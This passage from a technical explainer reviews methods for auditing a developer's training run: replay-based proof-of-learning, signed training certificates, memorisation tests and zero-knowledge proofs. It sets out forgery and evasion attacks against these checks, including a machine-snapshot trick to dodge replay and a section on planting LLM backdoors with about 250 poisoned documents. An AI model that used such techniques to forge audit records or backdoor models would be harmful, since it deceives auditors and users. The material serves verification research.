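With these limits, the same attack changed none of the answers at any segment length. Even without the safety margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the margin, they rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments when the team reused them for other datasets and settings. The system also caught every altered input in the segments it opened. For Qwen3-4B, changing one token of the declared input in a single-step segment typically produced gradient differences about 700 times the limit. A whole undeclared document would probably be even easier to detect.

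The system added 14.3% overhead to training when a committee of five replayed 5% of the 2,000-step segments. But that figure, like most of the Qwen3-4B results, comes from training about 25 million weights in one layer with the rest of the model frozen. A's pre-training would change every weight. Su and colleagues warn that the limits may not hold after large changes to the model, software or hardware. If A measured the limits for its own model, it could make its honest runs look noisier than they are and obtain looser limits. The auditor would therefore need to measure them by running A's declared code itself, on chips like A's.

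### Forcing identical results

The tolerance would be unnecessary if every honest replay gave exactly the same weights. Machine-learning software has settings that restrict calculations to repeatable methods. When Jia and colleagues used them on their smaller image model, the error from replaying the whole run fell from 0.955 to 0.569, but training became much slower and accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point. On a larger model, the settings didn't reduce the error, probably because most of the noise came from elsewhere.

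*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for the auditor to get exactly the same weights as the developer, even on a different type of chip. The developer trains at a higher precision than it needs and rounds the intermediate results. Where another chip might round the other way, the developer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. They can then compare hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them.

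Su and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the rounding-log method needs 4.75 times as much additional computation as their own method and about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer. Their setting favours their own method because they train only a small part of the model, whereas the rounding log must cover the calculations of the entire model. The ratios might be smaller for pre-training, but nobody seems to have measured them at the scale of a frontier model.

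Exact replay takes much less compute if the auditor uses the same hardware and the same compiled program as the developer. For a secret frontier model, the auditor would probably have to replay the steps on A's own machines.

### Training Witnesses

In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma describe a small program that runs beside the training code, records every step, and immediately replays about 1% of them. The program produces a signed certificate, which an auditor can check on an ordinary processor without repeating the training.

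The certificate begins with hashes of the starting weights and of the compiled code that performs one training step. It also contains a single-use number that identifies the attempt, so that A can't keep restarting until it gets a lucky selection. The code for a step must be self-contained and limited in size, because otherwise A could hide training data in the code and declare nothing. For each step, the program then does the following:

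1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimiser's state (the running averages of past updates) and the batch of data.
2. After the training step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It calculates a pseudorandom number from these records, which selects about one step in a hundred for replay.
4. If it selects the step, it runs the committed code again from the saved state and compares the results.
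5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it discards afterwards.

A can't remove or reorder records without breaking the chain. It also has to commit to a step's result before the program determines whether to replay that step.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program uses a shorter fingerprint, called a sketch. The program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns, and hashes the product θQ. The auditor can recalculate θQ from a released model and allow for small rounding errors, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely after any rounding difference. A change δ to one row of weights leaves the sketch the same only if δQ = 0, which requires changing at least l + 1 weights in the row if Q has l columns. With 20 columns, for example, A can't hide a change to fewer than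 21 weights.

During a replay, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight. Liu and Sharma prove this limit on the chance of missing a false change to the weights:

```
chance of a miss ≤ 1 − p · G / N
```

Here p is the probability of replaying the step, N is the number of weights in the model, and G is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter. The proof covers a cheat who designs each change to escape the sketch, but its limit on the chance of missing such a change is very weak. If A alters 21 weights out of two billion and the program replays 1% of steps, the limit is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

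Ordinary training on undeclared text is much easier to detect, because it changes most of the weights and the optimiser's state, which the program compares in full. Replaying any such step should expose it, so the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is about 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300.

Liu and Sharma's experiments with altered data match their theoretical rates closely. At a 1% replay rate, the system almost always detected text inserted, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. A would be more likely to escape detection by concentrating the changes in a few steps. If each of A's steps used 10 million tokens, ten false steps could hold 100 million undeclared tokens and would escape detection about 90% of the time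 at the same replay rate.

The team also attacked the sketch directly. They tried to change how a finished model with 100 million parameters responds to chosen texts, without changing the sketch or the model's behaviour on the training text. The system detected every reported attempt, even those restricted to directions that Q ignores. In exact arithmetic, those changes would leave the sketch the same, so the system probably detected them through rounding errors, which a more careful attacker might avoid. For a model that A releases, the certificate also contains a hash of all the weights, which would expose a later swap.

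The overhead is low for a system that records every step. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The experiments covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters and measured these overheads over 100 million tokens of training. A frontier run would use thousands of chips and trillions of tokens. The overhead could be smaller at that scale, because the program does much of its work while the chips wait for data from one another, but this is an untested guess.

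### Asking what was in the data

The certificate also lets an auditor ask whether A trained on a particular passage. For each run of L consecutive tokens in the data, the program records a rolling hash:

```
h(r) = d(r)·a^(L−1) + d(r+1)·a^(L−2) + … + d(r+L−1)   mod p
```

The tokens d are numbers, while a and the large prime p are fixed. To check a passage, the auditor calculates its hashes and searches for them in the certificate. A match is strong evidence that the passage was in A's data. If no hash matches, and the certificate is complete and true, A didn't train on any L-token stretch of that passage. This is more useful than hashing whole documents, because changing one comma changes only the hashes of the stretches that contain it. The method would still miss paraphrased text.

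A clean answer covers only the training in the certificate. To allow fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma don't restrict the starting weights, so A could begin with a model it had already trained on B's text. Deriving the starting weights from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do, would prevent this.

The rolling hashes also create a privacy problem for A, although Liu and Sharma describe the certificate as privacy-preserving. Anyone who knows a and p can combine two neighbouring hashes:

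```
h(r+1) − a·h(r) = d(r+L) − a^L·d(r)   mod p
```

The right-hand side contains only two unknown tokens. Liu and Sharma's experiments used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which gives about ten billion possible pairs, and a computer can search these quickly. If p is much larger than ten billion, usually only one pair will fit. If A published these hashes in order, B could probably reconstruct most of A's training text. That matters little for an academic model trained on public data, but A would have to keep the hashes from B and let someone else run the searches.

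### Trusting a program on A's machines

The program signs its records on computers that A controls, so its signing keys have to be hidden from A. Liu and Sharma do this with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner can run it but can't easily extract the secrets inside. They assume the developer can't imitate the program, copy out its code, or modify it without invalidating the certificate. The training code runs in the same Python process as the program, and they describe the protection there as "best-effort".

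If the assumption fails, sampling no longer protects B. A could use the keys to sign a certificate for a run that never took place, and every signature would be valid.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma did not conduct a full professional security audit and don't claim that the scrambling is completely secure. In their only reported attempt to break it, an AI agent, Kimi K3, worked on the program for eight hours and failed to produce a false certificate. *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, 2004) showed how to extract the key from the early white-box design that Liu and Sharma cite. That attack may not work on the newer program, but an eight-hour test is weak evidence that the program would withstand a year of work by a government laboratory.

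A government would also have more control over the machines than the system assumes. Liu and Sharma give the attacker the training script, data, memory and storage, but only an ordinary user's privileges. A state that runs its own data centre also controls the operating system, and might not need the keys. It could save a snapshot of the entire machine, run an undeclared step, and see whether the program selects that step for replay. If so, the state could restore the snapshot and run an honest step instead. The single-use keys might not prevent this, because restoring the snapshot would restore them too. The auditor could prevent it by receiving each record over the network before choosing whether to replay the step, since A can't rewind the auditor's computer.

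A also has reasons to refuse the program, which runs next to A's weights and data. The scrambling that hides the program's keys makes it hard for A to confirm that the program isn't leaking secrets. Neither A nor B would accept a program written by the other. Two companies might accept one from a security firm they both use, especially if a false certificate would expose A to a lawsuit. Hostile states probably wouldn't, because each would expect the other to attack the program or to have planted something in it.

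Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes that the recorder runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine instead of as a scrambled program. Such a machine produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. A could then inspect all the code, and B wouldn't have to trust a key hidden on A's computers. But the overheads of 1.19 and 1.11 come from the scrambled version, and Liu and Sharma give no comparable figures for the zero-knowledge version.

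## Forged transcripts and the tests that catch them

A forged transcript ends at A's real model but gives a false account of how A trained it. Some forgeries break faithfulness, because the training in the record never took place as described. Others break uniqueness, because A designs a second run afterwards that would genuinely end at the same weights. Researchers have published six main classes:

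| Forgery | What A does | Condition it attacks | Check that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient initialisation | Declares starting weights chosen to lie close to the finished model | Uniqueness | Starting weights derived from the dataset |
| Synthetic or reordered data | Designs or arranges data to push the weights where A wants | Uniqueness | Data order derived from the dataset |
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Faithfulness | Size of the weight change, replay, traces of earlier data |
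| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two real ones | Faithfulness | Memorisation test |
| Data addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | Faithfulness | Replay |
| Data subtraction | Declares data that it didn't use | Faithfulness | Memorisation test, then replay |

Much of this research concerns someone who has stolen a finished model and wants to claim to have trained it. The thief gains only if forging a transcript takes less computation than training the model. A is harder to stop because it also has the original data and checkpoints.

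### How forgers beat Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues expected that forging a record that could pass their replay check would take at least as much computation as honest training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that it could take less. They made up a series of checkpoints leading to a finished image classifier, then altered the training images, by amounts too small to see, until the record passed the replay check. The forgery was faster than honest training even when the forger used a slower graphics chip.

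Zhang and colleagues split an image collection into two parts, trained a model on one and forged its training record from the other. The forged record passed replay even though it contained none of the images used to train the model.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attack depended on a lenient auditor. On one of the image datasets, the forgers had assumed 100 steps between checkpoints and a normalised tolerance of 0.1. When Fang's team reduced these to 10 steps and 0.01, the attack failed.

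But Fang and colleagues found two forgeries that take less computation and need no such leniency. In one, the recorded steps are so small that each falls within the tolerance whatever data the forger names. This passed at a tolerance of 0.008 on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 (about 270,000 weights) and the larger ResNet-50, even when the auditor replayed every step. The other works when the auditor replays only the largest weight changes. A forger who knows that the auditor will check five changes in each pass through the data can make five large, genuine ones and invent the rest.

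Both forgeries still work against an auditor who follows the original rules. Auditors can counter the one that hides behind large changes by selecting segments at random after the commitment. To counter the one that uses tiny steps, Choi and colleagues adopt a proportional measure from Fang's team. They divide the replay error by the average distance the weights moved in the recorded and replayed versions of the segment. If the declared training hardly moves the weights, the replay stays near the start of the segment while the record moves on. The score then approaches 2, the highest possible value, whereas an honest segment should score close to 0.

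Fang and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet prove a scheme of this kind secure. A proof would need a precise model of hardware noise. It would also have to show that knowing the finished weights doesn't help a forger find a second genuine sequence of training steps that produces them, which is an open problem in learning theory.

Their experiments do support the seed defence's assumption that runs from different starts end far apart. They trained ResNet-20 repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the data order. Each run's final weights had a length of about 55, and the runs ended about 71 apart on average. Two vectors of that length at right angles would be 78 apart, so the final weights had little in common.

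### Swapping the data but keeping the checkpoints

In data forging, A keeps its true checkpoints and changes only the data in the record. It looks for a different batch that would have moved the weights almost exactly as the real one did. If it finds one for every batch that contained B's text, it can claim it never used that text.

The researchers who developed these attacks considered the remaining errors too small to distinguish from hardware noise. Critics replied that an auditor should accept no error at all, since the same seeds, software and chips give the same result every time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that an auditor with different chips can't insist on zero error, but that a forgery succeeds only if its error is about as small as that of an honest replay.

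They measured both kinds of error on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, recomputing each honest record ten times. The comparison depended on how much of the batch the forger replaced and on the number format used in training:

| Share of the batch replaced | Number format | Forger's error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
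| All of it | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One item in 2,000 | float32 | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One item in 100 | bfloat16 | From about equal to 10 times larger |

The bfloat16 format uses 16 bits and keeps fewer significant digits than float16, so honest replays differ more and a forger can hide larger changes. A single item is easiest to replace when the model already predicts it well, because both the item and an equally well-predicted substitute barely affect the training step. Early in training, the model predicts most items badly, so the forger struggles to find a substitute with a matching effect. The forger would have to succeed at every point in the run where the item appeared.

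On this evidence, A can't replace whole batches without an auditor noticing, but A might sometimes hide one item. The results may overstate how well an auditor would detect forgeries in practice. Frontier developers train with much larger batches, often in bfloat16, and Suliman and colleagues note that large batches and low precision both make forgery easier. The auditor also has to set the tolerance correctly. In one of their examples, an auditor who allowed only the error seen on its own chip, about 10⁻⁸, would have rejected an honest record from a different chip, where the error could reach 10⁻⁶.

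Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches could produce the same training step. For batches of one item, they prove this is impossible in a fully connected classifier, the simplest kind of neural network. For larger batches, infinitely many matches can exist, but there is no known efficient way to find one made of valid images, meaning images with every pixel in the permitted range. They conjecture that the search is infeasible.

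If A had derived its seed from the dataset, even a perfect match wouldn't hide the forgery, because A's real checkpoints wouldn't fit the altered data. Data forging is therefore a greater threat in reinforcement learning, where the seed defence doesn't apply.

### Training code that contains the finished model

A forger can falsify the training program instead of the data. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that trains on the declared data but also pulls the weights towards a finished model stored inside it. Someone who replays the program gets the recorded checkpoints, because the program did produce them.

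This could be a serious problem for B. A could run such a program on a false dataset, using the correct seed and data order, and steer the training run to the model A had already trained. Replay would succeed, and the model would show signs of having learned the declared data because it would in fact have learned it. A would need a good deal of extra training, but might consider that worthwhile.

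Chang and colleagues assume that the auditor receives a program it can run but can't realistically inspect. B's auditor should insist on readable code and run it with no access to other files. A size limit like the one in Training Witnesses would also help, because a few pages of code can't hold the weights of a frontier model.

Chang and colleagues say that nobody has repaired the replay-based schemes that earlier forgers broke, although they don't discuss the seed defence. They also defeated a scheme that checks six statistics of the checkpoints without using the training data. With five passes through the data between checkpoints, an honest record and a forged one matched on five of the statistics. On the sixth, where a lower value should indicate honesty, the forgery scored 0.019 and the honest record 0.021.

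In one test, the auditor uses the checkpoints to construct a small set of synthetic images that would have produced a similar training run, trains new models on them, and measures how accurate those models are on real images. A genuine record should yield better synthetic data, because the real data shaped its checkpoints. In experiments with three image classifiers and two image collections, the honest record scored higher than every forgery when the synthetic set was largest.

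The program with the finished model inside it was usually the hardest forgery to detect, and in one case the honest record scored only 7% higher than it. With smaller synthetic sets, a forgery often scored higher than the honest record. The test also picks the best of several competing records, which suits a dispute over ownership, but A would submit only one record. Chang and colleagues leave the test's use on large language models to future work.

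### What a model remembers for a while

The test of the data order relies on models fitting text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues use the same effect to check every segment with much less computation than replay. They measure it with a memorisation score M for each item d, and with the change in that score over segment i, written Δ:

```
M(d, W) = average loss on unseen items − loss on d

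Δ(d, i) = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1))
```

The loss is the model's prediction error, and the unseen items come from the validation set, which is chosen using the seed and held back from training. Suppose that during a segment the average loss on unseen items falls from 3.0 to 2.9, while the loss on one declared document falls from 3.0 to 2.6. The document's score rises from 0 (3.0 − 3.0) to 0.3 (2.9 − 2.6), so Δ is 0.3. Comparing against the loss on unseen items removes the improvement the model would have made on any similar text.

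Choi and colleagues tested the effect on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset, and divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens. On average, the score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then declined gradually. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a random data order, but remained when they trained for two passes.

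They also examined the 70-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. The effect grew stronger with model size, which is encouraging for audits of frontier models, though a billion parameters is still small. The effect seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, so an auditor should probably replay more of the late segments.

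Most individual items showed the effect, so the auditor can test a small random sample instead of the whole segment. But the scores of recent and older data overlap, and one document's score is weak evidence of whether A used it.

Calculating these losses would take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. For each segment, the auditor uses four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data. Two are of the segment's own items, tested at the checkpoints before and after it. The other two are of unseen items and items from the whole training set, both tested at the later checkpoint. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same item, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. For the trillion-parameter model in Shavit's projection, that would be 53 H100 chips working for a year, not counting any replay. The auditor would also need access to every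 checkpoint, which in A's case means ten petabytes of weights.

### Skipped data and invented checkpoints

If A declares data that it didn't use, the skipped items should look like unseen ones. The auditor can turn this into an upper limit on how much A skipped. It first finds the value of Δ that separates the lowest 10% of unseen items from the rest, then counts how many of the segment's declared items fall below the same line:

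```
λ = share of declared items below the line
    ÷ share of unseen items below the line
```

Suppose A skipped a fraction κ of the segment. About 10% of the skipped items will fall below the line, as unseen items do, so at least κ × 10% of all declared items will be below it, even if every item A used is above it. Dividing the share of declared items below the line by 10% gives λ, so λ ≥ κ. If the auditor samples 1,000 declared items and finds 12 below the line, λ is 0.12, so A skipped at most about 12% of the segment.

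The limit is an estimate, because the auditor works from samples. It also holds only if skipped items behave like the validation set, which they might not if A skipped documents that closely resembled others it used. A high λ doesn't prove that A skipped anything, because items that A used can also fall below the line. Choi and colleagues treat a high λ as a reason to replay the segment.

In tests on GPT-2 with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data missing, λ consistently separated the honest segments from the others, including those with only 5% missing. The tests used 1% samples and 20 random seeds.

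The memorisation test also exposes invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then invented the checkpoints between that one and a final model by taking weighted averages of the two. They chose the averages so that the loss on unseen data followed the same curve as in a real run. The memorisation scores still revealed the forgery, because the averaged models showed no extra memorisation of the data they had supposedly just learned. A forger could fix this by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the right data, but that would move the weights further and might make the forgery detectable in another way.

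A glued record joined two GPT-2 runs, switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped abruptly there, as Jia and colleagues had predicted. The later checkpoints also showed no trace of the data from before the switch, which a model normally forgets only gradually. The auditor could therefore detect the join without replaying that segment of training.

### Data that A never declared

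The memorisation test can't detect data addition, because the auditor can't calculate a score for a document it doesn't have. A model trained on undeclared text will still score normally on the declared text. B could give the auditor a list of suspect documents, and a sudden rise in their scores during one segment would be good evidence that A had used them. But this would work only if B could guess what A had hidden.

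Choi and colleagues simulated additions to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. They added either 50% more web text or 5% more data of a different kind, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, or less than 0.3% of the run. The memorisation test detected neither addition. But the weights moved unusually far during the altered segments, and replaying those segments on the declared data gave clearly different results.

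The auditor can therefore compare the weight changes in all segments and replay any that stand out. It should also replay some random segments, because if A had added data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger and none would stand out.

A could hide a spike by skipping as much declared data as it added, so that the segment contained the expected amount, but the skipped data would raise λ. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend using these checks together. They also recommend replaying every segment that fails any of them.

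Together, the checks are much stronger than random replay alone. An auditor who replayed 100 random segments would usually miss the 16 segments' worth of exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. But if A trained on those exchanges in addition to the declared data, the affected segments would hold twice the declared amount of data, and their weight changes should stand out. If A used the exchanges in place of the declared data, λ would be close to 1.

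Spreading the exchanges more thinly would make random replay more likely to catch A. If they made up 5% of each affected segment, they would occupy 320 segments, and 100 random replays would include at least one of these 96% of the time. Catching A this way depends on replay detecting a 5% change in a segment, as it did in the GPT-2 experiments.

A much smaller addition in one or a few segments can escape all of these checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger such as a particular phrase. They also say their tests would miss a small direct edit to the weights, and that a forger might hide a large weight change by temporarily using smaller steps than it declared. Forgers might also combine attacks in untested ways.

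In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly depended on model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In their main experiments, the trigger only made the model write gibberish, and a more complex backdoor might need more documents.

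Assuming 2,000 tokens per document, 250 documents would make up 0.05% of one of A's segments. That is a hundredth of the smallest share that Choi and colleagues added in their tests, so it probably wouldn't cause a visible spike in the weight changes. If A put one document in each of 250 segments, 100 random replays would include at least one of those segments 92% of the time, and a check as sensitive as OVIG might then detect the document. The same number of replays would miss all 250 documents 99% of the time if A put them in a single segment. Later training might weaken a backdoor planted early in the run, so the auditor should always replay the last few segments. The auditor would have to check every step to rule out added documents anywhere in the run.

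## Proofs that reveal nothing but the verdict

An auditor needs A's weights and some of A's data to replay a segment or test it for memorisation. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it lets A convince B that a calculation is correct without showing B the numbers used in it.

### What the proof asserts

A zero-knowledge proof of training supports a claim of this form:

```
Public:  commitments to the dataset and the final weights,
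         and the training rules (or a commitment to them)
Secret:  the dataset, all the weights and every intermediate result
Claim:   following the rules on the committed dataset
         produces the committed final weights
```

The proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest A can always convince the auditor. Soundness means that a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true.

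Most practical systems also aim to be succinct, meaning that the proof is short and much faster to check than the original calculation was to run. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often label a proof "ZK" when it is only succinct. A should be careful about this because a proof that is only succinct could leak A's data.

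### How an auditor can check numbers it never sees

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build their proofs on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose A claims that the four values of g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂, where each x is 0 or 1, add up to 9:

1. A adds up the values over x₂ only and sends the result, g₁(X) = 5X + 2. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
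2. The auditor picks a random number, say 10. A must now defend the value g₁(10) = 52.
3. A sets x₁ to 10 and sends g₂(X) = 32X + 10. The auditor checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 10 + 42 = 52.
4. The auditor picks another random number, say 4, and checks that g₂(4) and g(10, 4) are both 138.

If A had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so A could answer truthfully from then on and still pass only if the auditor happened to pick that point. Liang and colleagues' system picks from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only one round.

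In a real proof, g combines A's secret weights and intermediate results, so the auditor can't calculate the last value. Instead, A proves that value from its commitment, and random masks hide everything else.

### Proofs for one auditor and proofs for many

The auditor in this example has to take part because A must not know the random numbers in advance. A recording of the exchange wouldn't convince B, since A and the auditor could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system for proving that training followed a privacy rule, is interactive in this way. Its proof for a model with 41,000 parameters takes about 100 hours, and the auditor has to stay online throughout. Three rivals who didn't trust one another's auditors would need three separate proofs, which would take about 300 hours.

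A can make a transferable proof by replacing the auditor's random numbers with hashes of everything A has sent so far. A can't choose a message to suit the next number, because changing the message changes the hash. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so any number of auditors can check the same proof.

A transferable proof may still depend on one auditor's choice of what A had to prove. If B's auditor chose which training steps to test, another rival would have to trust that the auditor didn't warn A in advance. Choosing the steps with a public random value generated after A's commitment would avoid this problem.

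### What proofs of training have cost

Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a very simple kind of model. Kaizen and ZkAudit extended the idea to image classifiers in 2024. Liang and colleagues compare the costs:

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus 62 to commit | 30 s | 350 MB |
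| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step, plus 4 to commit | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 0.006 s | 9 kB |
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours | No lasting proof |

Checking a proof soon became very fast, but producing one remained slow. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months. GPT-2 has 12 times as many parameters as Kaizen's model, so proving the GPT-2 run would probably take much longer.

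Later systems extended these proofs to language models by covering only fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA (2026) takes about 250 seconds to prove one step on a model with 13 billion parameters. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step for their system. It combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 MB, which an auditor can check in under 0.2 seconds. At these speeds, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours with VeriLoRA and 5 to 9 hours with Akgül and colleagues' system, though the two systems' tests may not be comparable.

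Akgül and colleagues' system also replaces some of the model's usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. These raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%. The system's proof starts from a public model, so it can't show B what that model's developer used for pre-training.

### What zkLLMPoT certifies

zkLLMPoT is much faster because it proves one evaluation of the finished model and none of the training. The claim it certifies is:

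```
v = L( f(θ, S) )
```

Here θ is the committed weights, S is text the auditor chooses, and f is the forward pass, the calculation that turns text into predictions. L is a scoring rule, such as the average prediction error, and v is the score. The auditor chooses the scoring rule and an acceptable range for v, and A commits to its weights. The auditor reveals S only after both steps, so A can't adjust the model to do well on that text.

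Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affects the error, and an update that changes the weights. Liang and colleagues leave both out, along with the training data. If A had trained one model on B's text and another without it, both models could pass with the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

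B could use the system to check for the random numbers it hid in its documents, even if A keeps its weights secret. An auditor could have A prove its model's prediction error on 100 versions of a document, the original and 99 copies with different random numbers. If B accuses A only when the original number gets the lowest error, the chance of a false accusation is 1%. A would also have to show that the committed weights belong to the model it offers to users.

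For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof, so the 100 proofs would take about an hour and a half at most. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but A has to do this only once. A proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds, and the auditor could check it in under half a second.

These figures are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, not timings of complete proofs. Each proof covers only 512 tokens, uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and requires A to reveal the model's architecture.

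### Proving samples of a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the training itself, but only at randomly chosen points. After A has made the pre-training commitment, their design works as follows:

1. At every step, A's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model. A publishes these hashes in a chain.
2. Devices on the network hash the data that A's machines send one another.
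3. At the end of the run, the auditor signs the last link of the chain. It then reveals a random seed, to which it had committed before training, that selects the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
4. A loads the weights from a selected step and repeats the calculation on its own chips.
5. A feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which checks them against the published hashes and recalculates the selected numbers.

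Without the network record, A could invent a consistent set of hashes for calculations that never took place. If A can't produce the records for a selected step, the auditor must reject the run. If the auditor drew another step instead, A could withhold the records whenever a false step was selected.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the check with a two-layer network whose layers run on separate machines. Each number in the first layer's output comes from multiplying a row of inputs by a column of weights and adding up the products. The virtual machine confirms that the row and column match A's commitments, repeats the sum in the declared order, and compares the answer with the committed output. It then applies the layer's activation function and checks that the result appears at the right place in the message between the two machines. The auditor receives only hashes and a proof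 of about 200 kB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

Earlier systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model, because they use exact whole numbers, whereas training chips round after each operation. The new design splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks that the chip followed the rounding rules. This takes about 90 constraints (equations that the proof must satisfy) for every multiplication and addition.

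The training specification stays private, so B wouldn't learn A's exact architecture, but B could still infer the number of layers, the length of the run and the model's approximate size. The specification can contain only operations from a fixed list, so the checker should reject a program that pulls the weights towards a stored model.

### What 4,605 samples can show

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 random entries in each table of numbers they test. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that k samples miss them all is 0.99ᵏ. To bring this down to 10⁻²⁰, the auditor needs:

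```
k ≥ 20 · ln(10) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 4,583
```

The slightly higher figure of 4,605 comes from replacing −ln(0.99) with 0.01, which errs on the safe side.

This result applies to one table at one training step, and only if at least 1% of the table's entries are false. If a step uses 10 million tokens, an undeclared document of 2,000 tokens makes up 0.02% of the step's input, and 4,605 samples would miss it 40% of the time.

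The greater risk is that the auditor never tests the step that contains the false data. If 1% of the steps are false and it tests 1,000 at random, it will miss them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the auditor has a 1% chance of testing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the method "detection-grade", in contrast to a proof that every step is correct.

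With 10 million tokens per step, A's run would have a million steps, and the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint would fill 1,600 of them. Testing 1,000 random steps would have a 20% chance of missing all 1,600.

The auditor could improve on this by checking only whether randomly chosen inputs belong to the committed dataset. About 2,900 such checks would have a 99% chance of finding the exchanges. At $12 each, the paper's figure for its simplest proofs, they would cost about $35,000. Spreading the exchanges over more steps wouldn't help A, because they would still be the same share of its inputs.

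### Where the cost estimate comes from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which they assume cost $100 million to train. It is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token.

| Part of the design | Cost as a share of training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
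| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Producing about 10,600 proofs | 0.33% | Estimated |

The team puts the total overhead at roughly 2% to 10%. Only the overhead of repeatable training was measured over a whole training step, and it may be higher for a frontier model. It rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens. The test also didn't split individual layers across chips, which large runs often do. When the team separately tested the communication between chips that this requires, the repeatable settings reduced its speed by 64% to 89%. They think a custom program could avoid most of that loss.

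These percentages look surprisingly low beside an earlier estimate that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute that estimate to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Instead of such proofs, that paper recommends six main layers of verification, which rely on chip security, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

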